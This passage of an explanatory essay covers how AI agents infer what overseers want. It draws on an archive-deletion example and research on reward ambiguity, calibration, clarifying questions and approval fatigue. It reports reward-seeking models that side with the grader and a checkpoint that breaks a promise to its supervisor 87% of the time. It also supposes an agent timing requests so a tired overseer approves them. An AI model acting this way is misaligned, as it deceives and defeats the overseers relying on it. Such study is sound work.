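Armstrong and Mindermann find three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as a fitting pair can be, so the obvious remedy of preferring simple pairs may not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, as Solomonoff's prior does, rather than by Kelly's count of possible retractions.

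| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the archive's overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Cares about no file and clicks for no reason |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Values each click for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants the opposite of everything they do |

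A very short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, so these pairs are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be.

A similar problem remains even without the degenerate pairs. If p and R fit, so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add very little length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an overseer who wants the legal files kept from one who wants them destroyed and reliably acts against that wish.

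Armstrong and Mindermann can only conjecture that the pair most people would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail because they imply either no bias or the same bias everywhere.

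A critic replied that the conjecture could be false. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might work by computing their true reward function and planner and then combining them. The degenerate pairs contain the behaviour, so they would have to contain that program too, and a search that started with the simplest pairs would find the true one first. The critic didn't believe this was the case, but thought the paper hadn't ruled it out. The critic also thought the argument proved too much, since physics can be split into strange combinations of laws and initial conditions, yet Occam's razor works in physics.

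Armstrong answered that the true pair determines both the behaviour and a complicated record of which parts of it are mistakes. In Armstrong's analogy, two compressed files unpack to the same picture, but one also unpacks to a second, large picture. The file containing both pictures must be bigger, unless the first picture largely determines the second. On physics, Armstrong pointed out that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, because they are trying to predict the world. An agent that could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's actions were mistakes.

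The analogy depends on nobody finding a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour. Nobody has found one so far, which is some evidence for Armstrong's side but not proof. The critic has a stronger argument about the negated pair, which is probably slightly longer than the original, so a rule that always picks the shortest would choose correctly between them. But a prior based on length makes the longer pair less likely without ruling it out. If the negation adds five bits, the agent starts with odds of 32 to 1 against the opposite of what the overseer wants, and no evidence can improve those odds.

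### Why no method converges

If two pairs predict the same behaviour forever, an agent receives the same evidence whichever pair is true. It therefore gives the same answers in both cases, and any answer it settles on is false in at least one of them, so no method can meet the convergence requirement. The Ockham efficiency theorem compares convergent methods, and here there are none to compare. Genin's definition of simplicity doesn't help either, because each pair would count as simpler than the other.

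Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but it comes from the prior. Every observation is equally probable under both pairs, so if the odds between them start at 4 to 1, they are still 4 to 1 after a thousand batches. If the evidence eliminates every other hypothesis, the credences in these two pairs stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

The agent can still choose sensibly between actions. If the pair with a credence of 0.2 makes the final deletion wrong, running the deletion has an expected loss of 4. Asking the overseer would not help, because the answer would be the same under both pairs. The agent can therefore reduce the risk only by holding back the doubtful files, which is worthwhile if storing them costs less than 4.

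Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong, and that observation can't supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. The archive example relies on one too, because the finding that 40% of similar overseers had an exception assumes that those overseers really wanted what they later said they wanted. That assumption is sensible but can't be confirmed from the records.

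### What the overseer intends and what the grader rewards

A similar ambiguity arises when developers train an agent. In reinforcement learning (RL), a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. "Do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour wherever the grading is accurate. Unlike the pairs above, these two goals diverge where the grader makes mistakes, but in those cases following the grader earns more reward. If the grader is wrong about 10 tasks in 1,000, a model that follows the developers' intent earns full reward on 990, while one that follows the grader earns it on all 1,000.

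Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart after training. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs:

1. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, which describe a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another.
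2. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare the styles they use.

If each copy uses the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is reward-seeking. The documents have to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but did less well with the model trained to please users.

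They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

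| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks like the more honest of the two when it believes the grader rewards honesty, so good behaviour under grading is weak evidence of which rule a model follows. In the archive example, the overseer reviews the small batches but not the final deletion. A reward-seeking agent could handle every batch perfectly and still have no reason to treat the final deletion the same way.

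The trend was weaker on some coding evaluations, and the checkpoints are not the models that OpenAI released. The trend may also depend on the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of RL. But when Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

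Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for what makes a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates spread over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced by about 100 updates, while working out what the grader wants can be reinforced by all 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very improbable at first, enough variety can make it dominant.

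These results don't show that models adopt the grader's standard because it is simpler. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins because it is useful in so many places, and it can win even with a low prior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* does describe reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that score as well as possible in training, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thinking becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that training selects, but implicit priors over such patterns also affect which one results. These two influences are analogous to likelihoods and priors in Bayes' rule. Højmark and colleagues measured the outcome of training, which could reflect either influence.

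### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the overseer wants the contracts kept, and the agent has never considered contracts. The agent sees which batches the overseer rejects but not why. It expects the overseer to reject 10% of batches if there is an exception, and only a stray 2% if there is none. The overseer notices only some of the contracts and rejects 4% of batches.

After 300 batches and 12 rejections, the agent's credence in "no exception" has risen from 0.6 to over 0.99. Each rejection counts against that hypothesis, but the batches without one outweigh them, because the observed rejection rate of 4% is closer to the 2% it predicts than to the 10% predicted by the alternative. More evidence of this kind makes the agent more certain of a false hypothesis. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. When the truth is missing from the list, a Bayesian's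 credence tends under broad conditions to concentrate on the listed hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth.

The number of rejections is evidence against "no exception". Twelve is twice as many as that hypothesis predicts, and if it were true, a count that high would occur only about 2% of the time. For 40 rejections in 1,000 batches, the chance is less than one in ten thousand. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so it can't detect that they all fit badly. The agent has to check separately how well its favourite hypothesis fits. An Ockham agent gets a clearer signal if objections are never mistaken and always name a file. One objection to deleting a contract then refutes every hypothesis on its list, so it has no answer to give.

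An agent can also go wrong by assuming that the overseer knows what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so the evaluators rewarded it. Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. The robot would then correctly learn that people value grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

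In their model, *features* are the properties of behaviour that the person cares about. The true value of what the agent did is the amount of each feature multiplied by its value to the person, added up over all the features. The person's feedback is calculated the same way, with the same values, but it uses the amounts the person believes are present.

Suppose deleting a useless file is worth 1 to the overseer and deleting a payroll file is worth −20. The agent deletes 40 useless files and 3 payroll files, but the overseer doesn't notice the payroll files and scores the batch at 40. The batch's true value is 40 − 60 = −20. An agent that assumes the score accounts for every deletion, and already knows what deleting a useless file is worth, will conclude that deleting payroll files does no harm. An agent that knows what the overseer saw learns nothing about payroll files from this batch. If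 the overseer later scores a batch of 10 useless files and one payroll file at −10, having noticed the payroll file, the agent can work out that deleting a payroll file is worth −20.

Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs, taken over everything they observe, cover the combinations of features that can occur. They admit that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs, or even their full set of features, so they allow a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the correct one could. They suggest building such a model from large general-purpose AI systems, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

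### When the overseer's wishes change

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theory requires that an effect, once discovered, stays discovered. That condition fails if the overseer objects in March because they need the legal files, but the lawsuit settles in September. The agent can then no longer use the March objection to decide what to keep. If the overseer's wishes keep reversing, even an agent that always gives the right answer has to retract each time, so a high count of retractions may reflect an indecisive overseer rather than a bad method.

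One solution is to add dates to the hypotheses, so that each describes what the overseer wants at each time. Once the agent discovers that the overseer changed their mind in September, later changes don't overturn that discovery. If each extra change makes a hypothesis more complex, an Ockham agent that gives an answer will assume that the overseer's latest known wishes continue. This agent converges only if the changes eventually stop, and it never learns that the last one has happened.

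A Bayesian agent can allow for change by including its probability, but this limits how confident silence can make it. Suppose that before each batch there is a 1% chance that an overseer with no exception acquires one, perhaps because of a new lawsuit. Each quiet batch still raises the agent's credence in "no exception", while the chance of a change lowers it. The two balance when the credence reaches

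(0.1 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

This is below the 0.95 the agent needs to delete without asking, so even thousands of quiet batches are never enough. The same is true whenever the chance of a new exception is above about 0.55% per batch. The agent should therefore ask shortly before the final deletion, because an answer from the first week may be out of date.

Asking people what they want may affect their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values varied with something as trivial as the order of the questions. An overseer who has just answered three questions about lawsuits might ask to keep more files than one who has been thinking about the storage bill.

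### When the evidence depends on what the agent does

The archive calculations assume that each batch has the same chance of revealing any exception. If the agent chooses the batches and never includes the payroll folder, no number of reviews can reveal a payroll exception. Suppose the 0.4 prior credence in an exception is split equally among legal, payroll and press. Quiet reviews can rule out exceptions for legal and press but not for payroll, so the credence in "no exception" cannot exceed 0.6/(0.6 + 0.133), or about 0.82. An agent that ignores how it chose the batches will report 0.97 after thirty quiet reviews.

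An agent that accounts for the gap can identify where the remaining risk is. It can then review some payroll files, ask about payroll specifically or hold that folder back. Drawing a fixed share of the batches at random from the whole archive restores the guarantee of convergence, though a rare kind of file may take a very long time to appear.

The agent also affects how well the overseer responds. If it sends a list of 5,000 files late on a Friday, the overseer will probably approve it, but that approval is weak evidence of what the overseer wants. An agent rewarded for approvals during training would have a reason to send its lists then. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the planner and reward function can help define this kind of manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by their own standards.

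The result of training also depends on how the agent already behaves. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. Where the models switched often enough for training to reward it, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. Where switching was rare, training kept rewarding use of the key and almost never had a chance to reward use of the hammer. RL then made switching even rarer, removing between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the original model gave to the hammer.

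*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds in a simple simulation that a trait that goes along with high reward normally spreads even though nothing rewards it directly, but it can't spread if no action displays it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that a model's exploration determines which behaviour the reward evaluates. An agent that never asks its overseer anything during training earns no reward for asking, however useful the answers would have been. Developers who want it to ask before an irreversible deletion therefore have to make sure that it sometimes does so during training.

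## How language models infer intent in practice

Language models have no stated prior over what users want and no stated rule for dropping a conjecture, so researchers have to infer both from behaviour. They give a model evidence about someone's wishes one piece at a time and compare its answers with what the evidence supports. The models change quickly, and one of the best-known failures from early 2025 has already shrunk a good deal on some tasks.

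### Learning a stranger's taste in flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which makes 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

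The exact Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. It recommends a flight in each round without having to settle on one hypothesis about the user.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
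| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The best model needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the exact Bayesian had after one, and most of the others barely improved. Asking the models to reason step by step or extending the test to 30 rounds didn't help much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none belongs to the later generation trained to reason at length before answering. The human participants, who played with only 48 of the users, also fell far short of the Bayesian.

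*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. When 500 human participants replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but they still didn't improve with more evidence. An archive agent like this would have a reasonable prior for overseers in general but would learn little from the objections of the particular overseer it worked for.

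### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on conversations with one of two teachers. The "oracle" knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight, while the Bayesian assistant often guessed wrong in the early rounds. All three models did better when trained with the Bayesian assistant. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% accuracy with the Bayesian teacher and 61% with the oracle, Llama 3 8B reached 75% and 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% and 53%.

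The Bayesian is a better teacher than the oracle, even though the Bayesian makes mistakes and the oracle doesn't. A likely reason is that the oracle's early answers don't follow from anything in the conversation. Suppose a user has so far chosen one cheap flight and next wants an expensive non-stop one. The oracle recommends the non-stop flight, but the model has seen nothing that could have led it to that choice. The Bayesian recommends whatever the evidence favours, so a model that copies it can learn how to get from evidence to recommendation.

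The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma scored 66% on hotel recommendations after Bayesian training, 53% after oracle training and 37% with neither. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. This transfer matters because an exact Bayesian solution is hard to write down for shopping, or for most office work.

Every assistant did worse with human users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The Bayesian-trained models did better with these users than the exact Bayesian assistant used to train them. The exact assistant assumes that users never choose inconsistently, so a single careless choice can badly skew its inferences.

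Good recommendations don't show whether a model has anything like a credence. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The Bayesian-trained model made the same recommendation as the exact Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained model did so 69% of the time. The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the exact Bayesian assistant, it gave the option that assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the oracle-trained model.

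Tsvilodub and colleagues used *probes*, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In both trained models, probes recovered an approximation of the exact Bayesian's beliefs about the user, and it was more accurate in the Bayesian-trained model. Because a network can contain information it never uses, they also overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern representing a different belief, such as a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different one and stayed the same otherwise. On a scale where chance is about 0.5, the Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52.

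They also fed the decoded beliefs into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the exact Bayesian only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but raised the oracle-trained model's from 0.69 to 0.78. The oracle-trained model therefore held information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues earlier asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the user cared about each feature, recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

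These small models, then, can act in ways that don't follow from their credences, which the theory doesn't account for. A Bayesian agent with good credences and the right utilities chooses well by definition, but an overseer of a language model may have to check its beliefs and choices separately.

### Early answers that outlast the evidence

The flight task gives the model a complete question in every round, but in ordinary use, users often ask a question in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models do well when they receive the whole instruction and had a simulated user reveal it one piece per message.

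In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Making 60 takes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour. If the user hasn't yet mentioned the melting, a model may answer three hours, and must change its answer when the user does.

Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell by 39% when instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop. Most of the decline was in reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models declined as much as the others. The newest models tested, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude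 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025.

Laban and colleagues trace part of the problem to premature answers. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when the models answered, so answering early may not have caused the lower scores. Conversations also ended as soon as an answer was right, which may be the only reason some successful first answers counted as late. But answer length also supports their explanation. On four of the tasks, successive answers grew longer, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. The models seem to have built on their old answers when they should have started again.

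This behavior is far from what Kelly's theory recommends. An Ockham agent could also say "three hours" early on, but it would have to drop that answer once it learned about the melting. The models kept parts of answers that later messages had refuted. Laban and colleagues also found that the models filled gaps with assumptions nobody had stated, which violates Ockham's razor because it presumes more than necessary. A careless reading of the theorem might suggest committing early, as the models did, but early answers are tolerable only if the agent retracts them when they are refuted.

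Simple remedies helped only partly. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the request in every message improved performance by 15% to 20%, while warning the model that the conversation might start with an incomplete request added about 1%. Good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points after most of the randomness was removed from the models' output. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything into one message and start a new conversation, which removes the earlier guesses that the model did not retract.

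### When the request itself changes

Newer models handle piecemeal instructions better, at least in maths. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) extended the method to users who change what they want. A simulated user can add a detail, revise one already given, or switch to a related task that reuses part of the earlier request. By the end of every conversation, what the user wants exactly matches an existing test question, so the researchers can score the final answer automatically.

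The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed correctly.

| What happened during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details added later | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

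GPT-5.5 scored three points lower in maths when details arrived late. GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7 to 70.7 on problems from the same collection in the earlier study, though the two set-ups differ somewhat. GPT-5.5 also coped well when the user openly revised a detail, so it can evidently abandon an earlier assumption when told to. Late details still lowered its score substantially in search, where it may have spent much of its effort looking for the wrong thing. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so a four-point difference there is two tasks.

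Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and database work. In the archive, an overseer might ask the agent to list old files by department, then calculate their total size, and then delete them. The agent has to keep the same meaning of "old" but drop the grouping by department.

Some of the loss comes from misunderstanding what the user now wants. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request in maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two added details, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two task switches. But knowing the request wasn't always enough. Restating the correct current request to GPT-5.5 in every message raised its database score under task switching from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the conversation contained only that request. Tack and colleagues suspect that leftover context from earlier requests distracts the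 model.

In software repair, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero after six changes, and leftover context was probably not the only obstacle. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up the 100 tool calls they were allowed per message, mostly searching through code. The zero scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the user.

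Users form some preferences only after the agent shows them something. *ACCORD* tests this in shopping and travel, with 100 scenarios in each. For example, a runner may not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates but may want them on finding out, so asking about existing preferences wouldn't reveal this one. Other users want something that isn't available, and the agent has to discover this and negotiate an alternative. The five models tested could deal with preferences that the user had left out, but had much more trouble with these two kinds. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty before each step and decide explicitly whether to ask didn't improve the results.

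An overseer who has forgotten about the contracts might honestly answer "no exceptions", then change their mind when they see a contract in the deletion list. The agent could therefore protect the overseer better by showing them a short sample of what it is about to delete than by asking a direct question.

### How often models ask

Few studies measure how often models ask for clarification when working with people who are actually unclear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a human helper tells an AI worker which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The helper can see the target pattern but not the available pieces, so "the pink piece" may fit several. The study replayed individual moments from these conversations to three models, once with pictures of the pieces and once with written descriptions.

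| Model | Asked for clarification, with pictures | Asked for clarification, with text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5 asked questions less than half as often as its predecessor, even though about a third of the pieces it placed were wrong. When GPT-5 worked from pictures, it asked twice as often on turns where the original AI worker had chosen the wrong piece (22%) as on turns where the worker had chosen correctly (11%). When it worked from text, the two rates did not reliably differ.

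An agent can fail to ask because it doesn't know that it is uncertain, or because it knows and acts anyway. Poelitz and colleagues examined this most closely in GPT-4.1. The probabilities behind its chosen actions implied 97% confidence on average, but only 53% of its placements were right. When the researchers separately asked the model to divide its confidence among the pieces, it gave the chosen piece 55% on average. These stated beliefs were much better calibrated, but they were a poor guide to which placements were right. Given one right and one wrong placement, the model was more confident in the right one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

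Vague instructions made all three models more uncertain, as they should. Adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but did not make the models more uncertain. They tended to move their confidence from the right piece to one of the lookalikes instead of spreading it across the similar pieces. This is a serious problem for any rule that tells an agent to ask when its credence is below a threshold. If the archive held one folder for a live lawsuit and a similar one for a closed case, an agent might choose the wrong folder and be too confident to ask.

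The researchers also tested whether people catch such mistakes. They showed 210 participants recorded placements from the helper's point of view and asked whether they would accept each one. In the last three rows of the table, the worker's message included a precise description of the piece it had placed.

| Message from the AI worker | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
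| With a description | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

People who saw the original messages couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt helped a lot when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When they were based on the model's own uncertainty, people rejected many more correct placements and caught only a few more wrong ones. The description alone was more useful, and it requires no self-knowledge from the model. An overseer can check an archive agent's report that it is "deleting 412 files from Litigation 2019", but not one that says "deleting the old files as requested", which only repeats the instruction.

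Asking more questions isn't always better. In tests by Li, Lin and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra erred mostly by needlessly asking questions or changing constraints. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked too few questions, even with more reasoning effort. How much a model asks seems to depend heavily on the task and its wording.

### Why guessing pays

One explanation is that developers test and train models in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from writing it down and zero from leaving a blank. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. A model graded this way also gets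 nothing for saying "I don't know" or asking what the user meant.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide might rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts. A developer who uses these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses when unsure.

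They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's credence in its answer is *p*, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), and answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9.

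This exam rule expresses Horvitz's threshold for acting. The archive's threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer. Ordinary exam scoring in effect trains a model with a threshold of zero.

When the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at every level of caution by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Testers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

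The theory fits factual questions better than questions about intent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover a user who asks about phones and means landlines, because the error depends on something outside the conversation. Asking a clarifying question also differs from abstaining because a good question leads to a better answer later, which a test that ends after one message can't reward. Penalties for wrong answers would stop such tests from rewarding blind guesses, but wouldn't teach models which questions are worth asking.

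The same bias can enter through *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how five reward models scored answers with and without an expression of uncertainty. Ideally, a wrong answer should score higher when it includes one. On multiple-choice versions of grade-school maths problems, four of the five models scored the uncertain version of a wrong answer higher less than 6% of the time. After a correction that removed the bias from the models' internal representations, all five scored it higher between 46% and 66% of the time. Averaged over four sets of questions, the penalty for expressing uncertainty fell from between 9 and 31 percentage points to close to zero.

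These results concern the scoring, not the language models trained on it, so they don't establish how much of the observed overconfidence comes from the scoring. Still, the scoring clearly pushes models toward overconfidence. If training makes models more sensitive to what a grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues found in versions of o3, a grader that penalizes expressions of doubt will tend to produce models that understate their uncertainty.

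### Questions and approvals in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. The report also describes what happens when people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But many of these stops had little to do with vague instructions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, and seeking approval before an action for 11%.

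People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Each of these interruptions may mark a point where the agent should have asked, but we can't tell from the data. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that Claude itself classified the reasons. The figures come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover a product that people use mostly for software.

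Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for mistakes that people can reverse. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, but the archive's final deletion would be irreversible.

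Having users approve every step may offer less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than a real owner would. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

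Even so, they give a rough idea of how much an agent can learn from an approval. Suppose an overseer approves 97% of good deletion lists and, like the testers, 86.4% of bad ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the agent has understood the overseer by only 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. The agent would need 22 approvals to raise its credence from 0.6 to 0.95. If the overseer were as tired as the testers were after 50 requests, the multiplier would fall to about 1.02 and the agent would need more than 120. Both figures assume that each approval is independent evidence, so the agent would probably need even more approvals from someone who clicks out of habit.

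People review some requests more carefully than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Users who reject plans that often are probably reading them, although plans may also contain more to disagree with than single commands do. For the archive agent, one clear proposal that lists which files it will remove and which it will keep is likely to produce better evidence of what the overseer wants than a long series of small requests.
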